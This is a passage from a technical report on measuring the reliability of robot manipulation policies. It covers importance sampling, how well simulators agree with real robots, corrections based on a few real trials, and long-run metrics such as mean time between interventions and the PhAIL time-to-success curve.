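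Weights can also make an estimate unstable. A failure in an ordinary scene has a weight of 0.999 / 0.5, or about 2, as much as 1,000 sunlit failures. One ordinary failure would raise the estimate from 0.02% to 0.22%. If the tester had spent 99% of the rollouts on sunlit glasses, an ordinary failure would have a weight of about 100. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) limits the weights by always drawing some of the scenes from the real distribution. If that share is 10%, no weight can exceed 10. The method first explores to learn where failures occur, then draws most of its scenes for the estimate from there.

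He et al. applied importance sampling to robots, using a small network to predict which scenes are risky. They ran the Go2 robot about 120,000 times. Random sampling would have produced about 43 failures at the robot's weighted failure rate of 0.036%, but the scenes predicted to be risky produced at least 681.

They also ran 50 trials on a real arm that had to put a banana on a plate. The original policy, π0.5, had an estimated failure rate of 11.2%, with a 95% interval from 6.2% to 16.7%. Ordinary sampling would have needed roughly 140 trials for an interval that narrow. But the weights were so uneven that, by a standard measure, the 50 trials were only as informative as about 12 equally weighted ones. The interval also comes from resampling the observed trials, so it may be too narrow if a heavily weighted failure happened not to occur.

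### The precedent from driving

Researchers have developed importance sampling further for self-driving cars. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues started with a traffic simulation based on recordings of real driving. They then trained the surrounding cars to make dangerous moves, such as cutting in front of the test car, at well-chosen moments.

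A run's weight is the product of the ratios *p/q* at every time step, so it can become extremely small or large over many steps. For example, a hundred ratios of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), earlier work by the same group, showed that a few changes to normal traffic are enough for testing. Most cars can therefore drive normally most of the time, and steps with no change have a ratio of exactly 1, so they leave the weight unchanged.

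On a simulated two-lane highway, the test car crashed in about one in 6.3 million runs of 400 metres in normal traffic, and in one in 311 runs in altered traffic. After the altered-traffic results were weighted to correct for the changes, the two estimates of the crash rate in normal traffic agreed to within the precision of the test.

Feng and colleagues required an estimate of the failure rate accurate to within 30% at 90% confidence. For a small failure rate *p*, this takes about 30/p ordinary runs, enough to see about 30 failures, so they would have needed 190 million runs in normal traffic. With the altered traffic, they needed 91,000 on average, about 2,100 times fewer. They also drove a real car among simulated vehicles on a highway test track. They reached the same precision in about 156 runs, compared with the 25 million they calculated for normal traffic.

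The estimates from altered and normal traffic agree, which shows that the weighting works. Both rely on the same traffic model, so their agreement doesn't show that the simulated traffic matches real roads. Feng and colleagues also varied only the moving vehicles and the shape of the road, and suggest that adding weather would require large amounts of recorded data.

### Why robot manipulation lacks these data

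Describing a highway scene and counting the possible moves is fairly easy. Feng and colleagues described the scene using the vehicles' positions and speeds, and gave each surrounding car 33 possible moves. Because many cars share the same roads, recordings of some drivers can help show what conditions others will meet.

A kitchen scene also depends on the lighting, the shapes, weights and slipperiness of the objects, and where people have left them. Kitchens and their owners' habits vary too. There seems to be no public record, comparable to recordings of traffic, of how often a household robot would encounter a wet glass, so a tester has to invent *p(x)*. He et al. measured failure over a pool of candidate scenes they generated themselves, and they caution that such a pool may not match deployment conditions. Their 11.2% failure rate applies to that pool of banana positions, and the rate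 in a real kitchen could be higher or lower.

Factories are in a better position because a workstation repeats the same job and its cameras can record every part that arrives. But those records cover only one workstation and may go out of date when the supplier, product or lighting changes.

Recording scenes before deployment would help estimate how often different scenes occur, but rare ones take a long time to count. If 1,000 recorded tasks include no wet glasses, then by the rule of three, wet glasses probably make up less than 0.3% of tasks. If the robot drops half of them, they could add up to 0.15 percentage points to its failure rate, more than seven times the 0.02% in the dishwasher example.

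Until such records exist, testers can report a separate failure rate for each kind of scene, and each site's operators can weight those rates by how often each kind occurs there. If a robot drops 20% of sunlit glasses, it will fail 0.4% of its tasks for this reason in a bright kitchen where one task in 50 involves a sunlit glass, and none in a basement without windows.

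## Checking a simulator against the real robot

The weighted trials of the Go2 robot by He and colleagues, the Q-DEG search and most perturbation benchmarks ran in simulation. Their failure rates are for simulated robots, and the real robots may do better or worse. Researchers call the difference between simulated and real performance the sim-to-real gap.

Results in a simulator differ from results on the real robot for two main reasons. Rendered images differ from camera images in colour, shadows and texture. Simulated physics differs from real physics, for example in how much a surface grips, how a rope bends, or how quickly the arm follows a command. A policy can do better or worse in the simulator than on the robot. One trained on real images may work well on the robot but fail in a simulator because the rendered images are unfamiliar.

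### Paired validation

To measure the gap, a tester runs the same policies from the same starting states in both worlds:

1. Choose several policies, ideally ranging from poor to good.
2. Fix a set of starting states and recreate each one in the simulator.
3. Run every policy from every starting state in both worlds, with the same instruction, time limit and pass criterion.
4. Average each policy's scores in each world and compare the averages.

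Matching the real and simulated starting states takes some care, and the Toyota team's picture overlay works for this too. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (Zhang, Sha and colleagues, 2025) used it with pictures of the simulated starts. Real and simulated rollouts may also be judged differently. In that paper's tests, people judged the real rollouts, while a program judged the simulated ones from the objects' exact positions.

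### Two measures of agreement

Suppose a tester has *N* policies, and policy *i* has a real success rate Rᵢ and a simulated one Sᵢ. The Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √(Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²),

where R̄ and S̄ are the averages over the policies. It equals 1 if the points (Rᵢ, Sᵢ) lie exactly on a rising straight line, and is close to 0 if the two rates have no linear relation.

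The mean maximum rank violation measures how serious the simulator's ranking mistakes are. For each policy, the tester finds all the policies that the simulator ranks wrongly against it and takes the largest gap in real success rate to any of them. A policy with no wrong rankings scores zero. The metric is the average of these scores over all policies, so lower is better.

Here is an example with three policies:

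| Policy | Real success rate | Simulated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The real rates differ from their average of 0.6 by 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3, and the simulated rates differ from their average of 0.4 by 0.1, 0.2 and −0.3. The products of these differences add up to 0.13, and the squares add up to 0.14 for each set of rates, so r = 0.13/0.14, or about 0.93. The simulator reverses the order of A and B, whose real rates differ by 0.1, but ranks C correctly. The violation is therefore (0.1 + 0.1 + 0)/3, or about 0.07.

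Both numbers look good, but an engineer who trusted this simulator would pick B over the better policy A and would expect B to succeed 60% of the time, when its real success rate is 70%.

The correlation also depends on which policies the tester chooses. Suppose their true success rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the tester measures each one with 20 real rollouts. At around 70% success, chance adds an error of about 10 points to each measured rate, so even a perfect simulator would typically reach a correlation of about 0.44. If the true rates had a standard deviation of 25 points, the same simulator would reach about 0.93. A high correlation may therefore mean only that the policies' success rates differed widely.

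### Scenes built by hand

With SIMPLER, a simulator released in 2024, Li, Hsu and colleagues were the first to show that simulated tests could rank real manipulation policies. They built each scene by hand and adjusted the simulated arm until it responded to commands like the real one. To make the images realistic, they placed a photograph of the real background behind the simulated arm and objects.

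The photograph is correct only from the position where it was taken. Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *PolaRiS* that this rules out moving cameras, including the wrist cameras that most current VLAs use. They add that SIMPLER's results correlate poorly with the real performance of recent policies, and that each new scene needs a lot of manual tuning of light and textures.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (June 2026) compared SIMPLER with two newer simulators, VLA-Arena and REALM. The team matched nine table-top tasks to tasks on a real arm and ran five VLAs, three from the π family and two versions of GR00T. They changed the image, the layout, the instruction's wording or the object to be handled. They ran each combination of policy, task and type of change 20 times in simulation and 5 times on the real arm, for totals of 11,800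 simulated and 1,115 real rollouts. The table gives the Pearson correlations between the simulated and real results.

| Simulator | Image | Layout | Wording | New object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.09 | not tested | 0.40 |
| REALM | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

With five policies, a single correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only two of these eleven do. The real success rates are also noisy, because each comes from at most 45 rollouts and so has a standard error of about 7 percentage points when it is near 50%. The table therefore can't show which simulator is best, and the paper warns against treating it as a definitive ranking.

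### A recipe for raising the correlation

*A Practical Recipe* recommends checking which changes hurt the policies most, as well as how the policies rank. On the real robot, new objects hurt them most, followed by changed layouts, reworded instructions and changed images. Only REALM reproduced this order. In VLA-Arena, changed layouts hurt the policies far more than new objects did, so an engineer using it might work on the wrong weakness.

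The second recommendation is to fine-tune each policy on a few demonstrations recorded in the simulator before testing it there. A policy that has only seen real images may fail because the simulator looks unfamiliar, and the fine-tuning removes some of that disadvantage. In REALM, it had the following effects, averaged over the four types of change:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.785 | 0.878 |
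| Rank violation | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| Error in the relative damage of each change | 0.110 | 0.041 |

The fine-tuning is meant to make the simulated results more informative, so the success rate doesn't have to rise. On a cube-stacking task, the π policies succeeded less often after it.

The team tried fine-tuning with 5, 10 and 20 demonstrations per task, and 10 gave the best agreement between the simulator and the real robot. With 20, the simulator still ranked the policies fairly well, but it was less accurate about which changes reduced performance most than it was with no fine-tuning at all. The team suspects that the policies had started to memorise the simulated tasks and had become less sensitive to things like the wording of the instruction.

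The team compared these amounts using the same five policies and the same real rollouts, so the gain at 10 demonstrations is probably somewhat smaller for new policies. A tester who follows the recipe should check the chosen amount on a policy that was not used to choose it.

The paper also argues that a simulator's realism matters more than an exact match between simulated and real objects. In one REALM task, the team replaced a banana with five other objects in turn, including a carrot and a cucumber, and the policies' ranking stayed the same each time. But this test covered one task in one simulator, so it can't show that realism explains the differences between the three simulators.

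### Scenes rebuilt from scans

PolaRiS replaces most of the manual work with a video scan. The user films the empty scene for two to five minutes, with a printed pattern in view to set the scale. A program works out where the camera was in each frame and represents the scene as many small flat discs, each with a position, size, orientation, colour and opacity. It adjusts the discs until pictures rendered from them match the video. This technique, called Gaussian splatting, can render the scene from any angle, including that of a moving wrist camera.

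The discs provide only the appearance, so the program also extracts a solid surface from them and loads it into a physics simulator to model contact. It attaches the robot's discs to the parts of the arm so that the discs move with the joints. Another program generates a 3D model of each object from one or a few photographs. The user then arranges the scene and defines a pass criterion. According to Jain and colleagues, a new scene takes less than 20 minutes of a person's time and less than an hour overall.

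One study tested four VLAs in six scenes, each set up on a real table and rebuilt in simulation, with 20 real and 50 simulated rollouts per policy in each scene. The Pearson correlation between real and simulated scores averaged 0.9 across the scenes, and the lowest was 0.81. With only four policies, unrelated scores would reach 0.9 in a single scene about 5% of the time. All six scenes are much less likely to reach 0.81 by chance, although the scenes are not independent because they share the same four policies.

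For comparison, Jain and colleagues ran the same policies on LIBERO. Nearly all of them scored between 90% and 95%, although their performance on the real robot ranged from weak to strong.

The result depends on fine-tuning, as in REALM. Without it, the correlation was too low for the simulator to rank the policies reliably. Jain and colleagues recorded about 350 demonstrations in 15 other simulated scenes, then trained each policy for 1,000 steps on these demonstrations mixed with its original data. The test scenes shared no objects with the training scenes, so the policies couldn't have memorised how to handle them. Much longer training lowered the correlation again.

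To find out why the policies needed this fine-tuning, the researchers ran an experiment in which the real arm moved but the policy received simulated images. The results indicated that differences in appearance, such as slightly different light and missing shadows between objects, caused most of the error. However, because of the fine-tuning, the simulator tests an altered copy of each published policy. If a policy is unusually sensitive to shadows, the fine-tuning may remove that weakness from the copy but not from the original.

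PolaRiS is weaker on physics. It uses default friction values, and the user estimates each object's mass. Jain and colleagues tested only rigid objects and say that soft objects and complicated contacts are still difficult for current simulators.

### Ropes and soft toys

Zhang and colleagues used Gaussian splatting for tasks with soft objects. They modelled each object as a dense network of small masses joined by springs. A person was filmed handling the object, and a program adjusted the springs' stiffness until the simulated object moved like the real one. For rigid objects, the springs were very stiff.

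The phone they used to scan the scene records colours differently from the robot's cameras, so they also fitted a formula that converts one set of colours to the other.

The robot had to pack a plush sloth into a box, thread a rope through a clip, or push a T-shaped block to a target. Zhang and colleagues trained ACT, Diffusion Policy, SmolVLA and π0 only on real demonstrations, and tested checkpoints of each from several points in training. They ran each checkpoint 16 to 27 times per task in simulation and again on the real robot. The table shows the Pearson correlations between simulated and real results, including those with one of the two corrections removed. The last row is for IsaacLab, a general-purpose simulator that could not simulate the plush sloth well enough for the packing task.

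| | Toy packing | Rope | T-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full simulator | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Without colour correction | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Without fitted physics | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| IsaacLab | not possible | 0.24 | 0.65 |

How much each correction matters depends on the task. Wrong stiffness did the most harm with the toy, whose limbs no longer fitted into the box. With the T-block, wrong friction hardly mattered, presumably because a policy that watches the block can keep correcting its push, but wrong colours changed where the robot pushed.

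Unlike the policies in PolaRiS, these policies needed no simulated demonstrations. They had been trained for one table, so the simulator only had to reproduce images like those in their training data.

Including early versions of each network raises the correlations, because these versions fail most of the time and are easy to rank below later ones. The rank violation is less favorable. For the rope task it was 0.17, so the average policy's worst ranking mistake involved a real gap of 17 percentage points. With so few rollouts, some of these mistakes may be due to luck in the real trials. The simulated success rates rose and fell with the real ones during training, but some were clearly inaccurate, such as those for SmolVLA packing the toy and ACT threading the rope.

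The simulator can still help an engineer choose which version of a policy to try on the robot. When Diffusion Policy learned to pack the toy, its success rate peaked after 5,000 training steps and had dropped sharply by 7,000, both in simulation and on the real robot.

### Learned video models

A learned video simulator is a neural network that takes recent camera images and the robot's next actions, and generates the images that should follow. The policy uses the generated images to choose new actions, and the loop repeats. The simulator has no explicit geometry or laws of motion.

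Because each generated image becomes part of the next input, small errors build up, as they do in imitation learning. An object may change shape or vanish from the gripper. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by training the network partly on its own imperfect predictions, so that it learns to recover from them. The training also includes real images so that the generated scene still responds correctly to the robot's actions.

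They tested eight policies in 4,186 simulated rollouts of 30 seconds each, starting from photographs taken in RoboArena, a shared real-robot test. This took about 100 hours on a high-end graphics processor. The language model GPT-4o then graded each video from 0 to 5. The policies' average grades had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 with RoboArena's published scores. With eight policies, the 95% interval is roughly 0.94 to 0.998.

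The grades give partial credit. A rollout gets a 5 if the robot finishes the task, a 3 if it reaches the object and the video then breaks down, and a 2 if it approaches the object without touching it. This keeps faults in the video from counting entirely against the policy. When Jeon and colleagues counted only successes, the correlation fell to 0.90. With the full grades but a different judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash, it was 0.94.

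If GPT-4o grades the first half of a video as a success, it doesn't grade the second half. A robot that puts a cup on a shelf in the first half and knocks it off in the second would therefore still get a score of 5.

Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting photographs to look like a nuclear facility, a spacecraft and six other places where testing is difficult. The policies' grades in these settings had a correlation of 0.97 with the ordinary RoboArena scores. They take this as a sign that the method could evaluate policies before deployment in such places, but no real robot ran in any of them. The ranking hardly changed when the background did, which would also happen if the video model left out whatever makes a nuclear facility difficult for a robot.

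In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller model for each task. One person needed about six hours to record 600 episodes of a robot handling the task's objects, and training took about 18 more hours on one graphics processor. The model generated 15 images a second and stayed stable for more than ten minutes.

Wang, Syed and colleagues compared four types of policy on four tasks, including hanging a rope through clips and sweeping up small pieces, with 20 starting states per task. The simulated and real scores rose together on every task. On three of the four, policies tended to score slightly higher in the simulator. The researchers argue that this bias doesn't matter when choosing between policies, which is right as long as the bias is similar for all of them. All the starting states came from the range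 covered by the training recordings, so the comparison doesn't test whether simulated scores match real ones with unfamiliar objects or a moved camera.

Another video model, the openly available Ctrl-World, did worse when Jain and colleagues tried it on their real scenes. It often generated impossible events when the robot touched an object, and its rank violation was 0.22. RoboWorld's result was much better, but it also involved different policies and far more rollouts, so the two studies don't show how much of the difference is due to the model. Jeon and colleagues still list long tasks with sustained contact as a weakness.

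### Why a correct ranking is not enough

Correlation and rank violation don't measure how close a simulator's success rates are to the real ones. If a simulator's success rate is always half the real one, its correlation is 1 and its rank violation is 0, but it gives 45% for a policy that succeeds 90% of the time on the real robot. If a simulator has only been shown to rank policies correctly, an engineer can't use its success rate as an estimate of the real one.

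Even if a simulator gives the correct success rate, the policy may fail in different rollouts in simulation than on the real robot. If a policy succeeds 70% of the time in both, and the outcomes are unrelated, they agree in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of paired rollouts. An engineer couldn't use that simulator to find out which cup position to avoid.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested π0 on a real arm and in a simulator with matched objects and starting positions. Its average score, which included partial credit, was 0.825 on the real arm and 0.820 in the simulator, but the correlation between paired real and simulated trials was only 0.59. When they left out the hardest starting position, the averages were 0.98 and 0.93, and the correlation fell to about zero (−0.05). They describe predicting the outcome of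 a particular real trial as extremely challenging.

A simulator is hard to check partly because the real robot's results vary between repeated trials. A third of outcomes changed when Cowling's arm repeated the same placements, so even a perfect simulator of that arm would disagree with a given real rollout about a third of the time.

The real robot may therefore still fail in a scene that the simulated one handles well. This limits the searches for rare failures in particular, because those searches depend on the outcomes of individual scenes, not averages.

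### Correcting the simulator with a few real trials

If a tester knows how far the simulator is off on average, its bias can be subtracted. Badithela and colleagues do this with prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines many cheap predictions with a few accurate measurements. The tester runs *N* simulated trials and *n* paired trials, each with a real score *Y* and a simulated score *S* from the same starting state. The estimate is

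average of S over the N simulated trials + average of (Y − S) over the n paired trials.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 60% of 1,000 simulated trials. In 50 paired trials, it succeeds 72% of the time on the real robot and 62% of the time in the simulator. The simulator underestimates the success rate by 10 points in the paired trials, so adding 10 points to the original 60% gives a corrected estimate of 70%.

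On average, this estimate is right however bad the simulator is, provided that both sets of trials come from the same mix of conditions. The simulator's quality affects only the precision. If the two sets are separate, the standard error is

√(Var(S)/N + Var(Y − S)/n).

At 70% success, the variance of a single pass-or-fail outcome is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Fifty real trials alone give a standard error of √(0.21/50), or about 0.065. Adding 1,000 simulated trials changes this as follows:

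| Evidence | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 real trials alone | 0.065 | ±13 points |
| With simulation, variance of Y − S is 0.10 | 0.047 | ±9 points |
| With simulation unrelated to reality | 0.093 | ±18 points |

In the second row, the 50 real trials combined with simulation give an estimate as precise as about 95 real trials would alone. In the third row, the variance of the difference is 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.42, because the simulator adds its own randomness and explains none of the variation in the real results. Giving such a simulator full weight makes the estimate less precise than using the real trials alone.

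When the success rates in simulation and on the real robot are equal, the variance of Y − S is the share of pairs whose outcomes disagree. A variance of 0.10 therefore requires the simulator to match the real outcome in 90% of pairs. In this example, simulation stops helping once about 20% of the pairs disagree. More simulated trials can't fix this, since even an unlimited number would only lower the value in the second row from 0.047 to 0.045.

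By this standard, a perfect simulator of Cowling's arm would make the estimate worse if the tester ran it once per start, because the real and simulated outcomes would disagree in a third of the pairs. Averaging many simulated rollouts from each start removes the randomness that the simulator adds. The variance of the estimate can then fall by at most a fraction equal to the correlation between repeated real rollouts from the same state. This correlation is about 9% for Cowling's arm. It is at least 57% for the first of Kress-Gazit and colleagues' shirt-folding policies, whose outcomes depended mostly on the starting state. Simulation can therefore save the most real trials for policies that behave consistently from the same starting state.

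For each real starting position, Badithela and colleagues averaged the results of 20 simulated rollouts, with the object placed within a 2 cm square around that position.

### What the correction saved

Badithela and colleagues tested two policies, Diffusion Policy and π0, on about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and generated a 3D model of each object from a single photograph. Diffusion Policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and π0 had trained on seven objects. The team repeatedly drew 60 paired trials from the full set and added hundreds or thousands of simulated trials with other objects. They calculated how many real trials they would need to get an equally narrow 90% interval without simulation.

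| | Diffusion Policy | π0, four starts | π0, three easier starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average real score | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Correlation within pairs | 0.70 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Variance of real scores | 0.104 | 0.138 | 0.014 |
| Variance of the difference | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.029 |
| Real trials saved | over 25% | over 20% | none |

Savings estimated from the variances alone would be larger, up to about 48% for Diffusion Policy with unlimited simulation. The measured savings are smaller because Badithela and colleagues used cautious intervals that hold for any number of trials. A less cautious method weights the simulator by how well it matched the real robot in the paired trials, which should limit the harm from a poor simulator. But in their checks, this method's intervals seemed to miss the true average more often as the number of simulated trials grew.

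A saving of 20% to 25% is about 15 to 20 trials here. That is small compared with the work of building the simulator and 120 object models, so the method makes most sense for a laboratory that will reuse the simulator for many policies.

The extra simulated objects also came from a different collection. With four starts, π0 averaged 0.82 in simulation on the models of the real objects, but 0.77 on the extra ones. The corrected estimate would therefore be about 0.78, while the measured real average was 0.825. The difference may be due to chance, or the extra objects may be harder to grasp. If they are harder, the narrower interval applies to a different mix of objects from the one used in the real tests.

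The last column matters most for a robot that is nearly ready to deploy. When a policy almost always succeeds, its real scores hardly vary, so a simulator that makes even a few wrong predictions adds more noise than it removes. For pass-or-fail outcomes at 98% success, the simulator has to match the real result in more than 98% of pairs before it helps. Each step of the ten-step job required 99.5% success. At that rate, the simulator could be wrong in no more than about one pair in 200, and checking that would take hundreds of real trials.

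## Measuring long runs without human help

A robot that works for hours at a stretch quickly completes the hundreds of real trials needed to show a 99.5% success rate. It also encounters conditions that separate trials miss, because each cycle starts from the state the last one left.

### How errors carry over

In most of the tests described so far, a person or a program restored the scene before every rollout. Suppose a robot lifts a tray, empties it and tries to put it back in the same place, missing by about 2 mm in a random direction each time. If someone resets the tray after each cycle, the robot never faces an offset of more than a few millimetres. Without resets, the typical offset after *n* cycles is 2√n mm, or 20 mm after 100 cycles. An extra error of 0.5 mm per cycle, always in the same direction, would move the tray another 50 mm over those 100 cycles. At 30 seconds per cycle,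 100 cycles take 50 minutes, so a test of single trials would miss this drift.

*HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) warns that when nobody resets the scene between jobs, the outcome of one job can depend on the outcomes of earlier ones. For example, a dropped part may block the next grasp. Its benchmark, 24/7-Bench, simulates seven industrial tasks without resets and counts completed, failed and unfinished jobs. The developer, Holiday Robotics, has tested it only with scripted motions and has not yet used it to compare learned policies.

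The robot and the room also change during a long run. Google Research's *The Importance of A/B Testing in Robotics* lists bumps, wear, changing light and battery charge, which affects motor torque.

Removing resets doesn't always test for drift. In *ScaleEvals* (Sandhu, Sick and colleagues, 2026), five policies worked in scenes that nobody tidied between rollouts. After each rollout, a vision-language model chose a new task that seemed feasible in the current scene. This cut the human work per 100 rollouts from four hours to five minutes. All five policies succeeded less often than in a separate test with manual resets (13.1% against 31.6% for the best one), but the tasks were different, so the drop can't be attributed to drift. If a cup tips over, the vision-language model can also choose a task that doesn't need an upright cup, while a robot on a packing line has to deal with the cup.

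### Counting finished tasks

Tasks per hour is the number of completed tasks divided by the hours the run lasted, so it depends on which time the tester includes. Suppose a robot succeeds in half its attempts. A success takes 10 seconds, while a failure uses up a 30-second time limit and then needs a 20-second reset. The robot completes 60 tasks per hour if the tester includes resets and 90 if the tester leaves them out.

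| Time included | Tasks per hour |
|---|---|
| Successful attempts only | 360 |
| All attempts | 90 |
| All attempts and resets | 60 |

*Mulligan* (2026) reports both an average completion time, which excludes failed attempts, and a throughput that includes them. *SuperSuit* (2026) also includes safety stops and resets, so its measurement is closest to what a factory would experience.

In October, the Chinese robot maker AGIBOT (2026) proposed a measure for whole fleets, called the "Worken". It multiplies the number of active robots by their autonomous working hours and by their output relative to a benchmark, such as a human worker. Ten robots that each work for eight hours at half a person's pace score 40. But a one-hour stop lowers the score by the same amount as 60 one-minute stops, even though the short stops would keep a person beside the robot all day.

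### What counts as an intervention

The mean time between interventions is

MTBI = T / K,

where *T* is the length of the run and *K* is the number of times the robot needed help. *K* depends on a rule that the tester chooses. Suppose that in one hour an operator presses the emergency stop twice, resets the robot ten times because it has run out of time, and refills the parts bin three times. The MTBI is 30 minutes if only emergency stops count, 5 minutes if timeouts count as well, and 4 minutes if refills do too.

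If timeouts count as interventions, the time limit also sets a minimum MTBI. *Habilis-β* (2026), a paper from Tommoro Robotics, includes one-hour simulated runs of three tasks with time limits of 15, 15 and 30 seconds. GR00T N1.5 completed only 0.5% of its attempts after ordinary training and had an average MTBI of 20.4 seconds. The three limits average 20 seconds, so this figure depends almost entirely on the limits rather than the policy, and doubling them would have roughly doubled it.

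A faster robot can have a shorter MTBI even if it makes no more mistakes per task. In the same simulation, Tommoro trained its own policy, Habilis-β, with and without a method that speeds up movements away from objects. The faster version completed 573 tasks an hour instead of 251, and its success rate was slightly higher (78.5% against 76.8%). Its MTBI fell from 72 to 39 seconds because it attempted more tasks per hour and so had more chances to fail.

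MTBI also doesn't measure how long each intervention lasts. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines an intervention rate as the share of time steps during which an intervention is active. A robot that needs 26 10-second interventions in an hour is under intervention for 7% of that time, while one that needs two 10-minute interventions is under intervention for 33%, even though its MTBI is 13 times as long.

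### One-hour runs on a humanoid robot

Tommoro also ran Habilis-β and two other VLAs for an hour each on a real RB-Y1 humanoid robot. The robot took an object from a supply bin with each hand and dropped both into an open box moving past on a conveyor belt. Each cycle changed the pile of objects for the next cycle. The operator recorded an intervention whenever the robot ran out of time or had to be stopped.

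Tommoro trained the other VLAs in two ways. One version learned from ordinary demonstrations, which stop after each success. The other learned from "play" data, in which people steered a robot without a set task, and from "cyclic" data, in which they repeated the task continuously without resets.

| Policy and training data | Tasks per hour | MTBI (seconds) | Interventions per hour | Cycles completed |
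|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, ordinary | 19 | 46.1 | 78 | 19.6% |
| GR00T N1.5, ordinary | 33 | 53.7 | 67 | 33.0% |
| GR00T N1.5, play and cyclic | 63 | 78.2 | 46 | 57.7% |
| π0.5, play and cyclic | 79 | 94.6 | 38 | 67.5% |
| Habilis-β, play and cyclic | 124 | 137.4 | 26 | 82.7% |

Every cycle ended in either a completed task or an intervention, so all four columns come from the same two counts. For Habilis-β, 124 completed tasks and 26 interventions make 150 cycles, of which 82.7% succeeded. The MTBI is useful for planning staffing, but it isn't separate evidence that the robot is reliable.

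Tommoro mainly compares Habilis-β with an ordinarily trained π0.5, which completed 19 tasks an hour. Most of Habilis-β's advantage comes from the training data. The play and cyclic data alone multiplied π0.5's throughput by 4.2, and switching from that version to Habilis-β multiplied it by a further 1.6. The results don't show how much of the 4.2-fold gain came from practising the transition between cycles, because the play data was also new.

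An hour is also a short test. If interventions occur at random at a constant rate, the 95% interval for MTBI is about 95 to 212 seconds for Habilis-β and about 69 to 134 seconds for the better version of π0.5. The difference between 26 and 38 interventions could easily be due to chance, although the difference in completed cycles is harder to attribute to chance.

The developer of Habilis-β designed the test, trained the competing policies and ran the comparison, so an independent repeat would be useful. Some of the rules may have helped the competitors. For example, the operator shuffled the objects in the bins after five interventions in a row, which probably helped mostly the policies that failed most often. Even with the best result in the table, the robot would need human help about every two minutes.

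### PhAIL

PhAIL, the Physical AI Leaderboard, is a real-robot benchmark that measures speed and failures together. Positronic Robotics launched it in March 2026 (Robotics & Automation News, 2026), and its founder published a paper on the method in May. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) tested π0.5, GR00T N1.6, ACT and SmolVLA on a Franka arm that had to move wooden spoons, towels, scissors or batteries one by one from one bin to another.

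All four models were trained on the same 449 demonstrations, about 13 hours of robot operation, using each developer's default settings. The analysis covers about 990 episodes. In 396 of them a person steered the same arm, which provides a human reference. A program chose the next model at random, and the operator didn't know which one was running.

A PhAIL episode lasts at most 30 seconds per item, so one with eight items lasts up to four minutes. The operator sets out the items before each episode and then intervenes only to stop something unsafe. The benchmark therefore tests several operations in a row, with about 4.4 placements per episode, but it doesn't test hours of continuous work.

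### The time-to-success curve

For each item, Arkhangelskiy measures *T*, the time since the previous successful placement or since the start of the episode. The time-to-success curve,

F(t) = P(T ≤ t),

is the share of operations that succeed within *t* seconds. A fast robot's curve rises early, and a robot that rarely fails has a curve that eventually gets close to 100%.

Some items never reach the bin. If a battery falls off the table, the arm can't get it back, so the benchmark records *T* as infinite. It does the same for items that the robot drops and hasn't picked up by the end, and for an operation that forces a safety stop. Because of these failures, the curve never reaches 100%.

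Running out of time is different, because the robot might have succeeded a few seconds later. If time runs out 25 seconds into an attempt, the tester knows only that *T* is more than 25 seconds. Statisticians call such a measurement censored, and the Kaplan–Meier method lets testers use it without guessing the outcome.

Suppose a robot makes five attempts. Three succeed after 10, 20 and 40 seconds, one runs out of time at 25 seconds, and one fails because the battery falls off the table. The curve rises to 20% at 10 seconds and to 40% at 20 seconds. At 25 seconds, the attempt that timed out is censored and leaves the calculation. The two remaining attempts, the failed one and the one that succeeds at 40 seconds, now represent the 60% that hasn't yet succeeded. At 40 seconds, one of the two succeeds, so the curve rises by half of that 60% and levels off at 70%. Counting the timeout as a failure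 would give 60%, and leaving that attempt out from the start would give 75%.

The method assumes that an attempt cut off at 25 seconds had the same prospects as the others still going at that point. This is doubtful in PhAIL, because placement times within an episode are strongly correlated (0.66 to 0.71), so time tends to run out in episodes where the robot is struggling. The curves may therefore somewhat overstate the models' performance.

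### How the usual measures follow from the curve

Take a robot that places 80% of items after exactly 30 seconds and loses the other 20%. Its curve is at 0 until 30 seconds and at 80% from then on. With a limit of 240 seconds, Arkhangelskiy's formulas give these results:

| Measure | How to get it from the curve | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate within 30 seconds | F(30) | 80% |
| Average time per operation, counting none as more than 240 seconds | Area between the curve and 100%, up to 240 seconds | 72 seconds |
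| Units per hour | 3,600 / average time of successful operations | 120 |
| Mean time between failures | Average time per operation / (1 − F(240)) | 6 minutes |

Every operation takes 30 seconds, and the 20% that fail take another 210, so the average is 72 seconds per operation. Dividing this by the 20% failure rate gives an average of 360 seconds between failures.

The time limit affects these measures as well. Raising it to 480 seconds would increase the mean time between failures from 6 to 10 minutes, although the robot would behave as before. On PhAIL's data, a longer limit also lowers the number of units per hour, because more slow successes then count.

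Arkhangelskiy prefers to summarize results as human-relative throughput. For each object, he divides the human reference's average time per operation by the model's, using the 240-second limit, then averages the four ratios.

### What the benchmark found

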